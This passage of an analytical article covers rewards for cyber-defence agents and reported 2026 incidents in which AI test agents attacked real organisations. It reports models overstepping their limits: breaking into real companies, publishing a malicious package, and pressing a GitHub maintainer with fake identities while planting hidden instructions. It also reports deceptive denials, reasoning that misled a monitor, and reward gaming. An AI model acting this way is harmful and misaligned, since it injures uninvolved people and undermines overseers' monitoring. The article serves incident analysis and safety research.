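Bates and colleagues claim that suitable sparse rewards produce "more effective cyber defence agents with lower-risk policies". The Yawning Titan results support both claims. In the worst 5% of results, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward left an average of 2.16 nodes compromised, compared with 6.52 for agents trained with the complex dense reward.

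The MiniCAGE results contradict the claim about risk. The sparse positive reward had a slightly better average (by 0.12 machines, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals), but its worst results were about 50% worse. An organisation that can survive a bad day but not a catastrophe might reasonably choose the agent with the worse average. The researchers acknowledge the gap in worst results in an appendix and suggest that more tuning could correct it, but they have not shown this.

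The agents also protected different parts of the network. When the defender was trained with the sparse positive reward, the attacker rarely got beyond the user computers, but it disrupted the factory about nine times as often as when the defender was trained with the CAGE 2 penalties. With those penalties, the attacker gained control of servers far more often but almost never stopped the factory, perhaps because the defender kept restoring the operational server.

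Which agent is better depends on how much harm a disruption does compared with a server break-in. Per episode, the sparse positive reward led to about 28 fewer cases of administrator access to enterprise and operational servers, but 0.25 more disruptions. If user computers are ignored, it is the better choice unless one disruption does more harm than about 113 such break-ins. A company worried about stolen data might accept the extra disruptions, but a chemical plant might not.

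The sparse positive-negative reward explicitly penalized disruption, yet agents trained with it allowed nine times as many disruptions as agents trained without the penalty.

The comparison also calls for caution because the agents trained with CAGE 2's penalties did much worse than several entries in the original competition. On CAGE 2's own scale, these agents lost 0.99 points per step, or about 99 per episode. Kiely and colleagues report that several leading competition entries lost only 11–14 points over 100 steps against the same attacker, and two plain PPO entries lost about 17 and 30.

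The two simulators differ. *CybORG++* (2024), which introduced MiniCAGE, reports that the original CAGE 2 simulator reliably penalised only some types of break-in. This bug could have inflated the competition scores, but it did not affect the points for restorations, which made up about 86 of the 99. The agents therefore restored machines so often that they did badly under their own reward. Bates and colleagues used mostly default training settings, so their comparison shows how well each reward works with little tuning. With more tuning, the best agent trained on the CAGE 2 penalties might do as well as or better than the best agent trained on a sparse reward.

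### What the ground-truth score leaves out

The ground-truth score is itself a proxy. It gives every compromised machine equal weight, so an agent that loses two laptops scores worse than one that loses only the factory's server. It also ignores any disruption the defender causes to the network.

In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained with the sparse positive reward restored a node in all 100 steps of an episode. The attacker was idle in about ten of those steps, so about ten restorations hit a clean node. These restorations don't imply that the agents misread the node as infected, because the reward had no penalty for restoring it. The agents scored 0.90, the best possible, but nobody could have worked on a computer that was restored at every step.

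Counting the harm from restorations might not change the ranking. In the same tests, agents with the complex dense reward restored a node in 81 of 100 steps and left an average of 5.65 nodes compromised. They would rank higher only if one restoration did about 25 times as much harm as leaving one node compromised for one step. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored machines less often than those with the CAGE 2 penalties, and 63 of their 66 restorations were on user computers, which probably inconveniences fewer people than restoring servers. Bates and colleagues fairly call this a more sparing use of the action, though the agents still restored each of the five user computers about 13 times in 100 steps on average.

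Whether anyone could tolerate this depends on how long a time step lasts, which the simulators do not specify. Restoring a laptop 13 times would be a nuisance if spread over a year, but would make the laptop useless if it all happened in one afternoon.

The score also doesn't measure false positives on a quiet network, because every test episode contained an active attacker. The CAGE 2 competition did check for this by including an attacker that takes no action. In those episodes, a defender that never restores a machine gets a perfect score of zero. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, report that their winning entry in the first CAGE challenge achieved this every time. This matters because most real networks are quiet most of the time, and an agent trained under constant attack may respond to attacks that aren't happening.

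Later designers have tried to account for users in the reward. CAGE 4 adds simulated workers who need the network. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the defenders lose points when those workers cannot use network resources, whether the attacker caused the outage or a defender did, for example by blocking traffic or restoring a machine. The organisers' description, *CAGE Challenge 4*, lists access to public services among the defenders' aims. This reward is closer to what an employer wants, but the designers still have to decide how heavily to penalise blocked work relative to the loss of a server to the attacker.

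### Rewards written by a language model

A language model might help people who find reward values hard to choose. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tried this at a US national laboratory and reported the work in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their defender protected a simulated network of 15 computers and could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The original reward, written by experts, deducted 20 points for placing a decoy and none for doing nothing.

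The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make the defender more "proactive". The model proposed a reward of 20 points for placing a decoy, plus 2 more in every later step, and a penalty for doing nothing. The agent would earn points for decoys whether or not they stopped an attacker, which could lead to the problem Goodhart's law describes. A decoy placed at the start of a 100-step episode would earn about 218 points, more than the 200 lost to four successful attacks at 50 points each.

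After the researchers asked for a version that treated decoys as a cost, the model proposed a loss of 5 points for placing a decoy and the same for doing nothing, with smaller recurring losses for both. It also supplied new values for the attacker's actions, to represent "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers. The researchers then trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and ran 50 test episodes. The table gives the number of steps before the attacker first achieved its goal, a figure that about 95% of episodes exceeded:

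| Values for the attacker's actions | Experts' defender reward | Decoys earn points | Decoys lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch policies to suit the attacker. Their experiment cannot support that advice, because the attacker followed the same rules in all nine combinations. "Stealthy" and "aggressive" refer only to how many points the defender lost for the attacker's actions during training. The experiment shows that a defender's success against one fixed attacker varies with the point values used to train the defender. Some of that variation may be chance, since each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks among 50 episodes.

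The results are still useful evidence about proxies. The language model had responded to the request for a busier defender by setting reward values that gave one agent points for decoys. With the original attacker values, that agent placed more decoys than the other two, but the attacker reached its goal sooner than it did against the experts' version.

### Tampered observations

A good reward does not protect an agent that receives false data. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker who changes what a defender sees during training. The network had 100 nodes and one critical server. The defender could isolate a node, reconnect it, move the server or wait. Its reward fell when nodes were compromised or lost their connection to the server, so it counted some of the lost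 service that the 2026 ground-truth score leaves out.

When there was no tampering, the agents learned to sacrifice a few nodes to save the rest. In the harder of two scenarios, they isolated five nodes in a particular order and preserved 82 of the 100.

The attacker then introduced false positives and false negatives into the readings. It could not inspect the defender's model, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it could see and used it to find the false readings that would make the correct next action look least attractive. The strongest version of the attack changed at most four readings per step, chosen from a list of only ten nodes, yet it captured the critical server in almost all trials.

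Ordinary errors did far less damage. The researchers had already assumed that the defender's detector would miss 10% of compromised nodes, and found no obvious effect as long as it caught at least 75%. Random changes to the readings also did less damage than targeted ones. A detector's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because a few targeted errors can do more harm than many random ones.

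The tampering also makes it harder to tell a misreading from a bad policy. During training, the agent misidentified which nodes were compromised. Once it had learned the wrong response from those errors, it could make the same mistake later even with accurate data. Investigators who replayed only the final incident with corrected readings might wrongly blame the reward, so they would also need to check the training data.

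Han and colleagues proposed that the defender search for changes that would reverse the suspected tampering, then train on the corrected readings. With this correction, the attacker captured the server in less than 30% of trials on average, down from almost 100%. When there was no tampering, the correction usually did no harm, and in the worst reported case the defender preserved one fewer node. But searching every node greatly slowed training, even in a 100-node network.

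### The distance from a real network

All these agents learned and operated in simulated or emulated networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 25 specialists, collected at a workshop in November 2025. It divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. First, the simulated machines, users and attackers may behave differently from real ones. Second, even if the simulation is accurate, designers may do a poor job of turning the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

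An agent can learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator that real networks don't share. The original CAGE 2 simulator had bugs that allowed this. For example, some machines were immune to attack methods that should have worked, so an agent could neglect them without losing points. Hicks and colleagues warn that if a simulation has no ordinary users, agents can also learn to stop attacks by seriously disrupting normal traffic.

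Simulated attackers are predictable too. Foley and Highnam trained one defender against an attacker that knew the network's layout. The defender lost an average of 10.80 points against that attacker and 61.05 against another that had to explore. Training a specialist for each attacker, with a controller to choose between them, worked much better overall, with losses of 11.01 against the first attacker and 5.84 against the second. The controller had trained against both attackers, so this doesn't show how it would cope with a third.

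The usual way to check for such problems is to run the agent on virtual machines with real operating systems before connecting it to anything important. The developers of CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, originally described a version that used such machines. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), the public release contains only the simulator, and the developers have confirmed that work on the virtual-machine version has stopped.

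The sparse rewards that did best in Yawning Titan are also hard to use outside a simulator. They give a point when no machine is compromised, which a simulator can check because it has a complete record of the attacker's position. On a real network, the defender has only its detectors. If its reward were based on them, it would still earn the point when an intruder went undetected. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend the ground-truth score only for designing and testing agents in simulation. To keep training its agent after deployment, an organisation would need another reward, based on things it can observe.

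## Claude models that mistook real companies for a test

Before releasing a new language model, AI companies also use simulated networks to measure how well it can break into computers. Anthropic tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that, during three of these exercises, Claude models had gone onto the real internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

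Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents a week earlier, after OpenAI reported that its own test agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and traced the three incidents to six of them. All six used exercises from Irregular, a security company. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

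Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems it comes across, because in many of the other runs it may never have come across one.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the target's name

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found the website of a real company with a nearly identical name.

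The model saw a working site with 433 users and called them real in its reasoning. But it inferred that the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It broke in, downloaded email addresses and chat histories, deleted a user account and continued until it lost access.

The model attacked this company in four runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact of the three incidents. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

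The model found names such as "ctf@example.com" among the site's users, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left. Traces like these could make a real site look more like part of a capture-the-flag exercise, so a break-in during one run may have reinforced the model's mistaken belief in the next run that the site was a test.

### Mythos 5 and the public package

In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a specific package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist. The model inferred that if it published one under that name, the company's computers would install it and run the code in it.

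When the model tried to register, it met PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and noted that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and because the systems gave the year as 2026. It took both facts as proof of a simulation, but the authorities were genuine and the date was correct.

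The model spent most of the run's 1,881 actions getting an account. It looked for a phone number to register with, couldn't find money to pay for one, and eventually found a way to register without one. It then published its package. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The model did not know the company existed when it published the package.

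### The research model that stopped

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was partway through the exercise when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real. Some results suggested that it was, such as a security certificate that exactly matched the published one, but others suggested that it wasn't, including a reply that seemed too fast to have crossed the internet. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

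The model scanned about 9,000 targets and mistook machines near its old target for those of other competitors in the exercise. It broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

### How the first conclusion survived

Mythos 5 had a good reason to start out believing in a simulation, since its operators had told it there was no internet access. It went wrong in handling what came afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far each new observation should move a belief:

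odds that the internet is real, after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if real ÷ probability if simulated)

The model should have treated the year 2026 as very weak evidence that it was in a test. People always use a language model after its training data ends, so it should expect dates on the real internet to be later than any it learned about. Certificate authorities also change over time, so not recognising one is weak evidence too.

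Suppose the model initially put the chance that the internet was real at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each later sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Three such signs should raise its estimate to 59%, and five to 93%. But a simulation could have produced any of these signs, so a model that checked only for that possibility would stay at 5% however many it saw. Mythos 5 reasoned much like such a model. When security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

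The calculation treats the signs that the companies were real as independent, which favors the model's critics, because a single very elaborate simulation would produce all of them together. But a simulation that elaborate is unlikely, and each new sign required a more elaborate one. The model made no systematic attempt to find out whether it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) measured the effect by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only 1% of actions, treated it as simulated in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. Some gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the operators' assurance that there was no internet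 and were asked directly whether the output was real. But these differences seem unlikely to account for all of it.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time it published, even though evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating. The figure rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the run to save space, which suggests that the model's own accumulated reasoning was sustaining its belief that it was in a test.

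When challenged, the model often became more certain that its target wasn't real. It once put the chance that the target was real at 5%, and when asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

Training may have contributed to the mistake. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards assuming it is in another one. In some faulty training tasks with no available solution, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts, and excused this by saying, correctly, that the website was simulated. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training. Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the model's behaviour in the incident.

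Mythos 5's repeated false statements that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which uses a language model to look for dangerous conduct in finished runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### What happened when researchers corrected the belief

Harm results from a misreading if accurate beliefs would have prevented it. Anthropic's researchers came close to testing this. They restarted each model partway through its recorded run, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it continued.

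| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing | None | about 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| | A flat statement that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, at the real company's site | None | 69% |
| | A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
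| | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, mostly only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, where it originally stopped | None | 94.5% |
| | Real company's name made fictional | 100% |
| | The model's reasoning opens by stating that the target is real | 0% |

The replays are imperfect because another model simulated the responses of the outside systems, and the records already contained many harmful actions, which may have made further ones more likely. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

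The research model is the clearest case of misreading, because it always stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. But its drive to finish the task seems to have contributed to the misreading. When the researchers showed it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked nothing, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

Mythos 5 also abandoned its original route when it was certain the target was real, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. When it was only unsure, it continued. The added signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. A model that gives proper weight to harming strangers should hold back long before it is certain. Mythos 5 therefore had both a false belief and a poor rule for acting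 under uncertainty, which is part of its objective. Asking only whether a corrected belief would have changed its conduct misses the problem with that rule.

### Why Opus 4.7 is a mixed case

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, which is why the business record changed almost nothing. But it was wrong about scope, and the attack ended when the researchers corrected that mistake with an operator's note. By the test, the mistake about scope was a misreading.

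The model questioned who owned the site or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of the replays, though. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none, although it had received no new information between the two questions.

Even the beliefs the model reported did not justify the attack. Given three descriptions of the site, it assigned an average probability of 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection. If *B* is the value of attacking a permitted target and *H* is the harm of attacking an uninvolved company, the rule for acting on a doubtful alarm justifies an attack only when 0.75*B* > 0.25*H*, so *B* must be more than a third of *H*. The value of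 capturing a flag in a practice exercise is less than a third of the harm of breaking into a company's customer database. The model gave these probabilities only when asked, so it may not have weighed the odds during the attack. If so, it pursued the flag without considering the possible harm, which is also a fault in its objective.

### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. The company pointed out that its models had been told something false, had kept to their assigned task and had shown no goals of their own. In the same post it criticised Mythos 5, saying the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever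 it believed about its environment. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the conduct was wrong whatever the model believed, a false belief cannot fully explain it.

*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, who welcomed the quick disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring and that agents were acting without meaningful human oversight. This operational criticism is serious because in at least one run a model spent over a thousand actions working to publish malware and nobody intervened. Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab spoke more directly about objectives. He told Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that an AI given a goal and left to choose its methods will predictably find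 some that satisfy the goal but fall outside its intended scope. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warned that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate.

Anthropic changed its position in stages. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it blamed weak operational security and, as a preliminary finding, two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The September assessment found the same two problems after a fuller analysis, but called the first biased reasoning. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on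 what Claude said it believed.

The later judgement is better supported. Anthropic is surely right that a sealed network would have prevented all of the break-ins, but the lack of one only explains how the models could reach real companies. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised that a company was real, or why Mythos 5 was just as ready to publish when it said that the registry might be real.

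The best evidence for the operational side is a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for giving up did not work because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times to end the exercise. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. A working exit might well have prevented the break-in. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

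After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases as severe. So far the company has been judging its own products, but it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement provides for an initial eight-week investigation with access to transcripts and staff. METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a company report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. A larger METR report on 5 November covered how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.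 Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that case.

### Whether newer models behave better

In July Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. It said this fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different exercises and saw different evidence, and two of them had only one run each.

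The caution was justified, because when researchers replayed the research model from the moment it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half the runs would still be going after 120 actions. If a run that fails to stop at first is unlikely ever to stop, many would go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but in either case the behaviour it had singled out for praise was largely luck.

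Anthropic made a fairer comparison after the incidents by building simulated capture-the-flag exercises and giving them to eight models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may be too high, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they said that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the results don't show steady improvement from older models to newer ones.

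Training choices seem to matter more than a model's age. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without those tasks because employees found that version more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A model that has learned to accept failure has less reason to look for another company's server when its target disappears.

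### Telling an agent where it may go

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. It also asks them to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference between a claim about the environment and an instruction matters when something breaks. A claim does harm if it turns out to be false. This one gave Mythos 5 a reason to explain away everything it saw, and it left all the models without guidance on what to do if they could reach the internet. An instruction applies whether or not somebody has left a connection open. An agent that finds itself online has either broken the rule or is about to, and it doesn't need to work out whether the internet is real.

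Anthropic also asks partners to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. The Opus 4.6 version and the research model had both lost their targets before they attacked anyone else.

The replays suggest that stating the scope helps, but that the effect can fade. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% if the model had taken one more turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, none stopped. But the assurance that there was no internet shaped the model's reasoning for well over a thousand actions. The model had a reason to keep repeating that assurance, because it allowed the task to continue, but no reason to repeat a reminder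 that ended it.

In a run that lasts a day, a limit in the opening prompt could therefore lose much of its effect long before the agent needs it, and operators may have to repeat it during the run. The simulated exercises in which Mythos 5 did severe harm 82% of the time did have a stated scope, but the only solution lay outside it.

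## UK test agents that went beyond their task's scope

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, used their internet access against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had given them this access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's models reached real companies through a connection left open by mistake.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. It asked the agents to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17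 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### What the agents did

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

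The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The agent seems to have thought the project was a way into the simulated network. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later study for AISI, quotes a model's argument that a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub every minute or two.

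OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also looking for a way in, found an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It used the token to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub. It also registered accounts with outside providers. In its second action, it made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

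### Why the counts are not a rate

The 19 actions across 122 runs were not separate incidents, so the 16% rate they imply means very little. AISI traces them mainly to a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. One run contained seven of them, according to a summary of the technical report on the page of Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Those seven included hiding the agent's identity, planting instructions and sending deceptive messages, all as part of one plan. Broader categories would have produced a smaller total for the same conduct.

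Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These 10 runs are not independent evidence, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

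The other five models accounted for the remaining 44 runs, about nine each, and AISI identified no unsanctioned actions in them. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a model that takes no such actions in nine independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 28%. None of these figures apply to ordinary use, where the developers' filters are normally on.

### How unstated limits make a goal harmful

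AISI had asked the agents to hack, so it found nothing wrong with the goal itself. It blames a combination of conditions. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made the task look impossible without going out of scope. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them what they must not do there. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. A general security alert on 28 July, about data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, exposed the activity.

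According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. Neither list covered the rest of the internet. A human tester would use the law and common sense to judge what else was off limits, and AISI had assumed that the models would do the same because of their training. AISI says it had not previously been clear that explicit instructions were necessary.

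A simple model shows why such a gap can go unnoticed. Let *p* be the chance that a route leads to the hidden data, *V* the value of retrieving it and *H* the harm that the route does to outsiders. The operators want the agent to choose the route with the highest *pV* − *H*. An agent that is rewarded only for retrieving the data ranks routes by *pV* and ignores *H*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete rewards have the same flaw. As long as the route with the highest *pV* is harmless, both rankings put it first, so the agent looks well behaved.

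Suppose an agent initially estimates a 40% chance of succeeding inside the range, spread evenly over ten approaches, and a 10% chance of getting in by deceiving an outsider. It starts with the range. After five failures, it uses Bayes' theorem to lower its estimate that one of the remaining approaches will work to 25%. After nine failures, that estimate is about 6%, so deceiving the outsider now ranks higher. The agent still has the same goal but has almost run out of harmless ways to pursue it. An agent could follow the same path without explicitly calculating any of this.

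A stated limit rules out any approach outside it, however likely that approach is to work. Once the agent has tried every approved approach, its best remaining choice is to report that it failed.

According to the summary on Schneier's page, the harder range sometimes came with instructions written for the older one, which made the task seem unsolvable as set. In the same model, an agent that believed this would put its chance of succeeding inside the range near zero from the start. That belief was a misreading, but it doesn't excuse deceiving a stranger, which the operators would not have wanted even if the task had been impossible.

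### Evidence against blaming the prompt alone

Some observers thought the outcome was predictable. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argued that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

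Their criticism of the set-up is fair, but the set-up does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI found that in some runs agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The prompt error was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, although it may have made it more likely. AISI's summary gives no count of these runs, so it is hard to say how much of the behaviour correct prompts would have prevented.

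The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic restarted the GitHub run from a particular point and gave several models the same history. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. An ambiguous prompt can't explain that difference, because every model had the same prompt.

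AISI also had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. It counted out-of-scope actions as cheating if a model took them as a shortcut to a goal, and every model it had tested for this had attempted to cheat. Looking for a shortcut is much less serious than using fake identities to pressure a stranger, so the study did not predict the severity of what happened, but it did give good reason to doubt that models would respect an unstated limit.

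Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour across several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix rather than a quirk of one company's training. He said the companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it but have not managed to.

### Whether the agents thought the targets were real

In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". But the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise, and it called the people it was targeting "personas". This resembles Anthropic's own incidents, in which the Claude models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation.

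Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much that belief mattered. During long runs, software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

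After about four additions, on average, the model said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 in 25.

| Change to the summary | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Attacked in every replay |
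| The same 16 facts and an order not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

If a false belief had been the whole cause, Mythos 5 should have stopped the attack once it was given the facts. The result suggests a fault in the objective: the model gave too little weight to the harm to outsiders. This isn't conclusive, because the edited summary could contradict itself, and the model may have kept believing the older account while it worked. The replays were also simulated, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

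The order not to attack worked much better than the facts did, which supports Anthropic's later advice to give agents instructions about the internet and not just claims about it. But there were only 25 replays, so the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order also appeared in a summary, whereas operators would usually put such a limit in the main instructions.

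Mythos 5 also defended its belief with poor arguments. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of these arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions.

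Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, clearly acted inconsistently with their answers. Even so, asking an agent about its limits before deployment may tell an operator little about how it will behave many hours into a difficult task.

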